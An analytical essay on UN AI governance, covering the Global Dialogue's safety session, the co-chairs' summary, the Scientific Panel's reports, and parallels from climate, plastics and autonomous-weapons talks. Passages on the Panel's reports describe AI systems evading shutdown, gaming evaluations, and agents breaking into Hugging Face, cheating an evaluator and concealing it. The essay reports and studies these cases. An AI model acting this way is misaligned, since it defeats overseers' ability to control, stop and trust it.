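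The UN received more than 1,500 submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first, according to the UN's launch announcement as reprinted by IT-Online. Transparency, accountability and human oversight were also rated highly. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July.

In this ranking, a group's first-placed topic may have been nearly tied with its second, because respondents could choose up to four topics. If, hypothetically, 90 of 100 governments chose capacity-building and 85 chose safety, capacity-building would come first even though most governments chose both. The ranking is also evidence against the idea that the public and the companies were indifferent to safety, but it doesn't show how many of them had catastrophic risk in mind.

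The groups also differ in their power to act on their preferences. Even if every UN member state had sent one submission, governments would have accounted for no more than 13 per cent of the total. But governments are the ones that will have to agree when the co-chairs hold intergovernmental consultations on common understandings in 2027.

The ranking could not have determined the initial choice of clusters, because the call for submissions already listed all four. IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes that call, which was open until 30 April. The co-chairs had consulted widely before proposing the clusters. After seeing the results, they could still have given safety its own session, but they kept the grouping.

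### The session on safety

The automatic transcript of the safety session, the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, shows how much the session's title determined what was discussed. The facilitator from the World Intellectual Property Organization opened by comparing AI governance to electricity, where countries use different plugs and voltages but travellers can charge their laptops because somebody has made adapters. The moderator then asked the first panel three questions, all about interoperability or fragmentation. The second panel also discussed interoperability.

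These are real safety matters. The adviser from the United Arab Emirates pointed out that countries have no shared system for reporting AI incidents, so a failure in one can recur in another before regulators there hear of it. Speakers could also stray from the questions, and several did. eTrade for all reported that panellists wanted safeguards throughout an AI system's life and criticized the lack of human oversight.

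In roughly the first two hours, however, nobody used the phrase "loss of control". The representative of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, came closest by relaying the Scientific Panel's caution that there is "no scientific guarantee that autonomous agents will follow their instructions". The agency wanted people to remain accountable for automated decisions to hold or clear a parcel. The microphone cut out, apparently because time was up, just as the representative began to describe the agency's response.

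Other speakers touched on the subject without naming it. Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, wanted AI agents to have verifiable identities and "effective revocation", which would let people withdraw an agent's permission to act. A member of the Scientific Panel from CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, said that developers should not be allowed to deploy a system whose risk exceeds a threshold set by government. Ministers in Seoul had planned to work on such thresholds two years earlier. Brazil's delegate said that "humans must retain final control", but gave examples such as credit, health care and public services. These examples concern control over decisions about people, which a government can lose even when AI systems follow their instructions.

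Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, mentioned catastrophic risk by name but wanted less emphasis on it. He said that when people hear "safe, secure, and trustworthy", "the instinct is to reach for catastrophic risk". He argued that the most widespread harm was already happening, because people can no longer tell what is real. Pakistan's delegate objected instead that a small number of states and companies define safety for everyone else.

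At the UN's main session on AI safety, attended by representatives of governments and companies, two hours passed with hardly any direct discussion of whether people could lose control of AI systems. The subject may well have come up in the last part of the session, because the speakers' list for that part included Concordia AI, an AI safety organization based in Beijing, and the International AI Safety Report, which both deal with risks from frontier models.

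The speakers' list was incomplete. Several delegations did not answer when the chairs called them. An Indian researcher sent a stand-in to read her statement on how to report AI incidents, and the stand-in said the researcher had been unable to get a visa at such short notice.

### What the co-chairs reported

The resolution calls for the co-chairs of each Dialogue to write a summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives an abstract of the first summary. The abstract lists four areas of "emerging convergence" and mentions risk in general terms, as something to weigh against AI's opportunities. It does not contain the words "safety" or "loss of control".

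| Topic in the resolution | Cluster in Geneva | Named in the abstract? |
|---|---|---|
| Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications | AI opportunities and implications | Yes |
| Capacity gaps | Bridging AI divides | Yes |
| Open-source software, open data and open models | Bridging AI divides | No |
| Compatibility of governance approaches | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Yes, as "interoperable approaches" |
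| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | No |
| Human rights | Human rights | Yes, especially children's protection |
| Transparency, accountability and human oversight | Human rights | No |

The abstract names only one topic from each cluster, so it omits one wherever the co-chairs had combined two. In two of these three cases, the omitted topic is the one closer to loss of control. From the safety cluster, the abstract mentions the compatibility of rules but not safety. The full summary may say more about the omitted topics, but CADE's account of it lists similar recurring themes: AI divides, capacity, human rights and children, and international cooperation.

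Lack of interest poorly explains why safety was omitted. Most groups outside government had ranked safety first, and it had a three-hour session. Guterres's technology envoy recalled in that session that Guterres had listed it first among four things to get right on the opening day. The Dialogue's other co-chairs, who ran the session, also gave it plenty of attention. In this respect, the omission passes the tests better than the missing passage on loss of control in the resolution.

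The agenda-control explanation is much weaker on motive. López and Tammsaar wrote the summary, and Tammsaar had used the launch announcement to call for "safety by design and meaningful human oversight". Both subjects are missing from the abstract, but he is unlikely to have suppressed them.

A better explanation is that the co-chairs chose to report areas of convergence, and governments do not agree about safety. According to Tanner and colleagues, the American delegate stressed adoption and economic growth, while the EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom. Pakistan questioned who defines safety. Capacity-building has far fewer opponents. Open-source models, which some governments see as a route to independence and others as a security risk, are also missing from the list. Such a list will leave out the most disputed subjects even if they took up much of the meeting.

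Campaigners for other causes had similar complaints. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* asks for the second Dialogue to name AI's environmental footprint explicitly. Since the process also pushed aside subjects unrelated to catastrophe, a deliberate campaign to keep catastrophic risk off the agenda is unlikely.

The omission could still have consequences, because the resolution requires the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to take earlier summaries into account when they look for common understandings. The first co-chairs have already recorded capacity-building as common ground. Anyone who proposes safety, or loss of control in particular, will first have to show that it belongs there too, perhaps by citing the Panel's reports or contributions from outside government.

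The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to chair it. They can identify new topics, and the resolution would allow them to hold a session on loss of control under either safety or human oversight. South Korea co-hosted the summit where ministers gave their most detailed description of the risk of AI evading human oversight, although its government has since changed. The May 2027 meeting may be the Dialogue's last, because the current mandate covers no later meetings, and governments will decide whether to renew it when they review the Compact.

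## What scientific panels are allowed to tell governments

A delegate who wants the New York Dialogue to discuss loss of control could cite the UN's Scientific Panel, if the Panel has written something worth citing. Governments can influence what experts write without disputing any of the science. They can choose experts who rarely find problems, or limit what the experts examine. They can rewrite the short summary that most people will read and leave the full report unchanged. They can also let the experts describe a risk but forbid them to say whether anyone should act on it.

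Governments can control an expert body by appointing its members, choosing its questions, approving its summary and deciding whether it can recommend action. The table compares the Panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the International AI Safety Report, a review of evidence that governments commissioned at Bletchley.

| Control | UN Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
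|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the experts | The secretary-general proposes 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them | The UK chose the chair, who leads the writers; governments nominate advisers | Governments and observer organizations nominate authors; a bureau that governments elect selects them |
| Who chooses the questions | The Panel, outside military matters | The chair and writers, within a mandate to assess general-purpose AI | Experts draft an outline and governments approve it |
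| Who approves the summary | The Panel's members | The chair and writers | Governments, line by line, with the authors present |
| May it recommend action? | No | No | No |

In September 2024, a group of UN advisers proposed a scientific body on the IPCC's model, as reported in The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). The Panel that governments later created differs from the IPCC most in that it doesn't need government approval for its summary or anything else it publishes.

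### Line by line at the IPCC

IPCC reports run to thousands of pages, and most officials read only the Summary for Policymakers. The authors draft it, governments send written comments, and the authors revise it. Delegates from member governments then meet the authors for about a week and go through the text on a screen, one sentence at a time. If a delegate objects, the authors suggest other wording, and a smaller group works on the hardest passages separately.

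A sentence normally needs consensus to stay in, so governments can remove a true statement. In the terms of the school-budget model, the fallback outcome for each sentence is omission. Governments cannot easily insert a false statement, because the authors can refuse any wording that contradicts the underlying chapters.

In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of a report on cutting emissions. The draft had figures that sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups. Emissions had grown most in the upper-middle-income group, which included China and Brazil. Under the climate treaty of 1992, rich countries had agreed to act first, and negotiators were due to finish a new agreement in Paris in 2015. A chart that separated China from much poorer countries could have been used to argue for asking more of China. Several developing countries objected, and when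 delegates couldn't agree on another grouping, they removed the figures. The same data stayed in the longer technical summary and the chapters, which governments accept without editing each line.

Robert Stavins, an economist who helped to lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote an open letter two weeks later. He said delegates had cut almost 75 per cent of the summary's text on his subject by removing whatever made any government uncomfortable. Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, who also helped to write the report, were more sympathetic to the governments. *Political Implications of Data Presentation* (2014) argues that the choice of how to group countries itself has political consequences. Even so, the Berlin deletion meets the tests for suppression better than any deletion from an AI text, because the figures were finished, the objectors had a clear motive, and a written rule let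 them succeed.

Berlin was not typical. Mach and colleagues (2016), in *A Multistage Crucible of Revision and Approval Shapes IPCC Policymaker Summaries*, compared drafts with approved texts and found that government review and approval usually made summaries 17 to 53 per cent longer, though politically sensitive passages shrank when consensus failed. They followed one summary through every stage and found that its authors had made most of the changes before the delegates met, mainly to improve clarity and rigour. Some of the researchers had helped to run the IPCC's work on climate impacts, so they had reason to think well of the process. Length is also a crude measure, because a summary can grow longer while losing its most important chart. Their result still suggests that approval rarely changes the science as a whole, and that it mainly harms the few findings that a government badly wants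 to remove.

### Who sits on the UN panel

UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the Scientific Panel, according to UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*. The General Assembly appointed the 40 experts António Guterres proposed for a term that runs until February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The Associated Press reported a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel nevertheless includes two Americans.

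Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the UN's AI Panel. Developing countries wanted states to give the Panel some guidance and play a larger part in nominations, while richer countries opposed any such role for states, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Almost everyone agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society group, asked the UN to exclude members with industry backing, as CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design* reported.

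The UN's AI panel includes members who work in industry. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* identifies one member from Google DeepMind and another from Microsoft. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists a research director at Meta and a managing director at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, who also chairs a Russian national commission on AI ethics. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving the Russian nominee, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

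An article in Tech Policy Press, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argues that the Panel has not shown how it secures its independence from companies or states. Members do promise not to take instructions from any government, and the staff who help draft the Panel's reports answer to the Panel on content. The Panel's money comes from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, so a few donors could weaken it by not renewing their support, though they cannot edit its reports.

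The companies don't appear to have toned down the Panel's first report. The Panel's members wrote that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, and they criticized the concentration of AI in a few firms. Readers can tell little from this about what the members may have agreed to leave out.

### Loss of control in the July report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, five days before the Global Dialogue opened. In the executive summary, it warned that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". It added that AI systems in laboratories had violated safety instructions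 in order to avoid being shut down, and that leading models were getting better at recognizing tests and producing misleading results.

No text from an AI summit since Seoul is as direct. But loss of control is not prominent in the rest of the report. It is the first of nine points under the sixth of the Panel's eight headline findings, which is on AI agents. The phrase appears five times in about forty pages. None of the report's ten boxes is about loss of control; their subjects include deepfakes in elections, chatbots that flatter suicidal users and mistranslated medical advice.

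The Panel treated uncertainty unevenly. It stated without qualification that the risk of losing control grows significantly as people give AI systems more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot manage this risk adequately. It was more careful about AI speeding up AI research, saying that "some forecasters expect" this. It gave no probability or date for a catastrophe and did not define loss of control. Its list of seven areas where evidence is too thin for confident conclusions includes jobs, the environment and biological weapons but, oddly, not loss of control.

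The treatment may be modest partly because the members had to agree among themselves. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the Panel with Yoshua Bengio, told reporters that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. She said that 40 scientists from different backgrounds work towards the middle ground, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. The members had about six weeks to write the report. A panel can therefore drop its strongest claims to reach consensus even when no government edits its work, although its members are arguing over evidence and have no treaty to protect.

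### Why the co-chairs would not recommend anything

At the same briefing, a reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to analyse AI models before their release. Bengio and Ressa answered that recommendations were not their job. The General Assembly had asked for "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" reports, so they had little choice, but they also defended the rule. Bengio said that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example. He thought recommendations would politicize the Panel and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa admitted that the answer "may sound like a cop-out", but said it made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

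Another reporter objected that the IPCC had spent decades describing the science of climate change and that this hadn't worked. Bengio replied that governments could look for common policies in the Global Dialogue, and that scientists were free to argue for policies elsewhere. This division of labour works only if the Dialogue takes up the Panel's findings, but the abstract of the first Dialogue's summary does not mention safety.

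The Panel is less strict in practice than its co-chairs suggested. In the report, it described the move from moderating content to regulating the design of systems as the "most urgent governance shift required". It also wrote that rules on liability and incident reporting need to take account of AI agents. But it avoided saying who should do what, and by when, so a minister can agree with the whole report without having a specific proposal to accept or refuse.

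Choosing which subjects a panel studies is political too, whether or not the panel makes recommendations. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* makes this criticism of the Panel's promise of a "balanced" analysis, since somebody has to decide what counts as a risk or an opportunity. During the negotiations over the Panel's mandate, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, asked for a working group on capabilities and risks that would count loss of control as a risk, but the resolution left the matter to the Panel.

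### The brief on AI agents

In July the Panel named the environment, child safety and governance instruments as possible subjects for its thematic briefs. It chose a different subject for the first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which it published on 21 September 2026 about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. No government had to agree to the change. The announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), states that the Panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval".

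This time the Panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Researchers had long thought that it could result from a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that allows it. Bengio said that all three conditions had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The agents had broken into Hugging Face, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating, and nobody had directed the individual steps.

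The immediate lesson the Panel drew was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. More seriously, it concluded that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The Panel did not estimate how likely severe loss of control was or when it might happen, but it refused to treat that uncertainty as reassuring, because stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. It reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as possible remedies, without recommending any.

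Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected to the subject and the framing. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and the failure was in secure design and oversight. They thought that words such as "cheat" and "sacrifice" shifted blame from the company to the model. They argued that existing liability law already gives governments grounds to act without relying on a disputed account of catastrophe.

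Tucker and colleagues make a good point about responsibility, and the Panel partly agreed when it faulted the cybersecurity. But establishing liability doesn't explain misalignment. A court can hold a company responsible for an agent's break-in without finding out why the agent ignored its instructions, which a regulator needs to know to prevent the next break-in. Tucker and colleagues are more persuasive when they say that the choice of a first case sends a signal, because a brief on child safety would have led governments to invite different experts and ask different questions.

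### The Safety Report and the summits

The International AI Safety Report is older than the Panel and narrower, since it covers only general-purpose AI. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl led more than 100 contributors to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser, but the experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content. Many advisers are officials. The British government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel members* lists, among others, the chief scientific adviser of a UK ministry and a senior Singaporean regulator.

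The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the latest edition, published in February 2026, gives loss of control its own section as one of eight risks. It counts only cases in which people have no clear way to regain control. The experts judged that systems at the time were not capable enough to pose this danger but were improving in relevant abilities, such as working autonomously. They reported wide disagreement about how likely it was. They also noted that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities from evaluators. The agents' escape five months later was not the kind of loss of control they described, but it makes their reassurance about existing systems look dated.

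A government should not count the Panel and the Safety Report as separate confirmations of the risk. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the Panel cited the Safety Report to support several claims about alignment.

Governments commissioned the Safety Report at one summit and made little use of it at later ones. The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit. It had a section on loss of control, but the Paris statement had no corresponding section. The next edition came out about two weeks before the Delhi summit. Bengio discussed it there on the morning of 20 February with Singapore's digital minister and the head of the UK's AI Security Institute, in a session summarized in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). He said the rise of autonomous agents was a notable change since 2025. The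 summit's declaration, already final by then, does not name the report. Bengio confirmed to *Time* that the United States, which had backed the previous edition, declined to back this one.

### Attention or independence

The case for letting governments edit a summary is that it makes the summary harder for them to disown. Every government at the Berlin meeting helped shape the text, and climate negotiators can treat an approved sentence as settled. The Safety Report did not bind summit hosts in this way.

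Governments can approve a panel's summary and still resist its findings in negotiations. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at a climate conference in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would not let the conference "welcome" the report. Climate conferences did not name a fossil fuel in a decision until 2021, after three decades of approved summaries.

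An independent body can be quick, which matters more for AI than it did for the climate. The Panel published its brief two days before the Security Council's meeting on AI, which Bengio attended. Line-by-line approval would almost certainly have delayed the brief until after the meeting. It is hard to tell whether the brief changed anything there, because the break-in was already well known.

Requiring governments to approve the text by consensus would probably also have removed the Panel's clearest sentences. Governments in Berlin cut what was most disputed, and loss of control is disputed among experts as well as states. Governments struggle to agree even on much less contentious matters. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that a General Assembly committee passed a draft about the UN's role in AI in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57,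 with 47 abstentions. The draft was a Russian text supporting the Panel and the Dialogue, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. The United States and the EU objected. The EU had welcomed the Panel itself, so its objection may not have been to the Panel's work, but governments this divided would struggle to approve a warning about AI by consensus.

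Morse and colleagues proposed a compromise that deals with the IPCC's main weakness, which is that a single determined government can be enough to remove a warning. Under their plan, a council of 40 states would review the annual report. Any state could add a footnote recording its dissent, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority. If the council failed to agree, the experts' text would stand. Deleting a warning about loss of control would therefore take 27 states, and any 14 could block the deletion.

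## Comparable cases in climate, plastics and weapons negotiations

For more than 25 years, governments left fossil fuels out of the decisions at climate conferences. The disputes over fossil fuels, plastic production and several kinds of weapon have all run longer than the one over AI, so they give some idea of what happens when a forum excludes an issue.

### Fossil fuels in climate decisions

The 1992 climate treaty mentions fossil fuels mainly to seek consideration for countries that depend on producing or using them. The 2015 Paris Agreement does not mention them. Both texts focus on emissions. An oil exporter can accept an emissions target because its customers might meet it by planting forests or capturing carbon. A call to use less oil threatens the exporter's income more directly.

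Oil exporters owe much of their protection in climate negotiations to the requirement for consensus. At the first climate conference, in Berlin in 1995, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers opposed a draft rule that would have allowed majority votes on matters of substance. Governments have never adopted the rule, so the conferences still decide by consensus. This gave the oil producers a veto over any sentence about coal or oil long before other governments seriously tried to include one.

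A country's veto can fail, because the president of a conference judges whether there is a consensus. At the 2010 climate conference in Cancún, the president, Mexico's foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, declared a consensus over Bolivia's objection. Presidents are unlikely to try this with a country as important to the talks as Saudi Arabia.

At the 2021 UN climate conference in Glasgow, the British presidency's first draft of the main decision called on governments to speed up the phase-out of coal and fossil fuel subsidies. Later drafts narrowed this to "unabated" coal power, meaning plants that do not capture their emissions, and to "inefficient" subsidies. In the closing session, India, with China's support, got the coal power "phase-out" changed to a "phasedown". The next year in Egypt, India proposed phasing down all fossil fuels, which would have put the same pressure on oil and gas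 producers. About 80 governments supported the idea, but the Egyptian presidency left it out of its drafts, so the conference never had to decide on it.

The breakthrough came at the 2023 conference in Dubai. The host, the United Arab Emirates, is an oil state, and the conference's president, Sultan Al Jaber, also ran the national oil company. The head of OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, wrote to its members urging them to reject any text aimed at fossil fuels instead of emissions. Al Jaber's draft of 11 December listed cuts in fossil fuels only among actions that countries "could" take. The EU, small island states and many others objected angrily. Two days later the conference adopted a new text, which calls on countries to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". A host's fear of failure usually helps reluctant states, but this host was itself reluctant,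 and its fear of failure probably helped the states that wanted stronger language on fossil fuels.

Governments have not managed to build on their 2023 call for a transition away from fossil fuels. At the 2025 climate summit in Belém, more than 80 countries backed a roadmap for that transition. An early draft of the main decision included the roadmap as an option, but a later draft dropped it, and the adopted text does not mention fossil fuels by name. The Brazilian presidency offered to write a voluntary roadmap on its own authority.

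At the 2026 climate conference in Antalya, the governments that wanted stronger wording used the veto themselves. Turkey and Australia, which shared the presidency, proposed an "Antalya pact" without clear references to curbing fossil fuels. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, the UK and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected it in the final hours of the conference, the longest of its kind ever held.

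Accounts differ on who was in the majority. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) describes a small group that blocked language on fossil fuels and a larger one that would not accept a text without that language. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU, which they say threatened to walk out. Citing unnamed sources, they report that the EU claimed the support of 130 countries for the roadmap, while groups that include more than 100 developing countries did not support it. Fewer than 200 countries take part in the talks, so the two figures cannot both be right. Some governments probably belong to groups whose joint position they do not share.

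The EU's refusal made sense because the pact might have weakened the Dubai sentence, which stays in force even when a later conference agrees on nothing. European Parliament Research notes that the draft's language on carbon capture could have allowed fossil fuel use to continue.

Climate negotiators also have a draft rule, quoted by Chatterjee and Kung, that automatically puts any item a conference does not finish on the agenda of the next one. In Antalya it applied to the programme on cutting emissions and to the way the conferences take decisions, so both will come up again without anyone having to propose them. AI summits have no such rule, so a subject that the last host covered drops off the agenda unless the next host chooses it.

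The change in wording has had little visible effect on fossil fuel use. The Global Carbon Project estimates that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached record highs in both 2024 and 2025. But the Dubai sentence gave a large group of countries something specific to defend, and some of them are now working on roadmaps outside the formal talks. *COP31 deadlock on fossil fuels and finance*, from the Fossil Fuel Treaty campaign, presents the failure in Antalya as proof that governments need a separate treaty.

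### Limits on plastic production

Talks on a plastics treaty began in 2022 with a two-year deadline, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). The main dispute is over whether to limit how much new plastic companies make. About 100 countries want the treaty to address growth in production. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. Most plastic is made from oil and gas. The United States would rather focus on reuse and better waste management.

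The UN Environment Assembly resolution that started the plastics talks asked for an approach covering the full life cycle of plastics, which seems to include production. But as in the climate talks, delegates argued about voting before they turned to substance. In Paris in 2023, Saudi Arabia, Russia and several other countries challenged a draft rule that allowed a two-thirds vote if efforts to reach consensus failed. Delegates spent about two days of a five-day meeting on the rule without settling the question. No chair has since put a disputed article to a vote.

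At Busan in late 2024, Panama proposed that the plastics treaty's members should set a global target for reducing plastic production, and about 100 countries supported it. The chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, issued a text whose article on supply included the option of having no such article. The talks ran out of time. When they resumed in Geneva in August 2025, his new draft had no article on production. Many delegations refused to work from it, and his revised version did not restore the limits. Premium Beauty News' *Plastic pollution*, an agency report, attributes the collapse that followed to opposition from oil-producing countries. Vayas had lost the confidence of the governments that wanted a strong treaty and had not won agreement from the others, who were content with no treaty.

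The talks then became less open. Jennifer D. (2026) reported in *Traité plastique* that governments elected Julio Cordano of Chile as chair in February 2026, and that a meeting in Nairobi that began on 30 June was supposed to revive the negotiations. Eco-Business' *As plastic talks move behind closed doors, observers worry* describes how people who want a strong agreement complained of being excluded. Cordano met the heads of delegations informally and wrote an "aid to negotiations" from what they told him, so outsiders had little means of checking his conclusions.

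His latest version, published in early December 2026, deals with production in a new article on the treaty's scope. Its optional wording would let delegates exclude either all production of new plastic or only limits on the amount produced. Under the same article, the treaty would not regulate "hydrocarbons and their derivatives". Cordano told the Associated Press that plastic products are not derivatives in this sense, but a government could later argue that they are.

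An exclusion in the scope article would last longer than the omission in Geneva. Members can later add an article on production to a treaty that lacks one. But if the treaty's scope excludes production, a chair can rule the subject out of order at every future meeting, and members would have to amend the scope before they could discuss a limit. Governments restricted the UN's AI panel in this way when they confined it to non-military matters.

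Environmental groups reacted much as campaigners in Antalya had. Ocean Conservancy's *A Gut Punch* condemned the text for abandoning reductions in plastic. A lawyer at the Environmental Investigation Agency told KSL that it "reads like the U.S. and Saudi wish list". Cordano answered that everybody must ultimately be able to accept the treaty. The wording is only an option, and countries can still remove it when they meet in Nairobi in March 2027. But after more than four years of talks, the roughly 100 countries that want limits have no treaty, and the subject is closer to being formally excluded than it was in Busan.

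### Autonomous weapons in Geneva and New York

Autonomous weapons are on the agenda of the Geneva weapons talks, but Russia and a few other military powers have prevented treaty negotiations from starting. Governments agreed in 2013 to discuss these weapons, and experts met informally in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal group of governmental experts followed in 2017. The forum can discuss the subject indefinitely without any government having to give anything up.

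In 2023 governments gave the experts a narrow mandate to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Dutch chair drafted a "rolling text" of these elements and revised it after each session. In September 2025, 42 countries declared the text good enough to start negotiations, and they sent the same statement to that November's annual meeting of the convention's members. According to Reaching Critical Will, that meeting skipped its general debate and ended after 31 minutes. The 42 countries therefore had no chance to argue for their statement there. A year later more than 70 countries were ready to negotiate.

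Supporters of a treaty had meanwhile gone to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly passed its first resolution on these weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The second, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024), passed by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, and China, India and Israel were among those that abstained, according to *artificial intelligence (AI)* (University of Padova Human Rights Centre). The third, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025), passed by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, and this time the United States joined Russia in voting against. In October 2026, 163 countries supported a fourth in committee, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (Stop Killer Robots).

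These majorities were large enough to start negotiations, but the sponsors did not request them. The 2024 resolution instead set up informal talks in New York that non-governmental organizations could attend (Klare, 2024, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*). Human Rights Watch (2024) attributes the modest request to strong opposition from a few states, notably the United States. The sponsors evidently valued American support more than a negotiating mandate, which they could have won without it.

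Early in September 2026, the Geneva experts agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News called it a first step towards treaty talks (*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then asked the convention's November review conference to open negotiations. Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the central sentence changed over the week.

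| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with both binding and non-binding elements |
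| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate", with "prohibitions and restrictions", but no promise that the result would be binding |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. He blames both Russia and the United States in his title, but reports only Russian objections from the last night. The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) confirms that countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a significant achievement, while ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

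The majority made every concession in that table to win over Russia, but Russia agreed to little more than further talks. The result is slightly better than the 2023 mandate because it has a date and points towards a single instrument. But after 13 years the convention still has no rules on these weapons. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike targets independently have already been used to some extent in war.

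### Treaties made without the major powers

"States serious about protecting people" would now have to look elsewhere, Løvold concluded. Governments have done this three times with other weapons.

| Weapon | Forum that had stalled | Where governments made the treaty | Initial support | Major powers outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Geneva weapons talks | Process led by Canada; text agreed in Oslo | 122 signatures in December 1997 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan |
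| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Geneva weapons talks | Process led by Norway; text agreed in Dublin | 94 signatures in December 2008 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan |
| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | Conference on Disarmament, Geneva | UN conference in New York under General Assembly rules | 122 votes in July 2017 | All nine nuclear-armed states |

Mines had also been on the agenda in Geneva, where the members of the weapons convention tightened its rules on them in May 1996 but did not ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to come back the following year and sign a ban. Only governments that endorsed the aim of a ban could participate fully in the negotiations in Oslo, and the rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and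 left when the other delegations refused. In the earlier example of states with ideal points on a scale, Canada had in effect removed State A from the negotiations.

The mine ban achieved a great deal even though some major powers did not join. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, legal trade almost stopped, and even the United States, which stayed outside the treaty, largely gave up using mines for two decades. The war in Ukraine has weakened the ban. Russia has laid mines on a huge scale there, the United States supplied some to Ukraine in 2024, and in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they were leaving the treaty.

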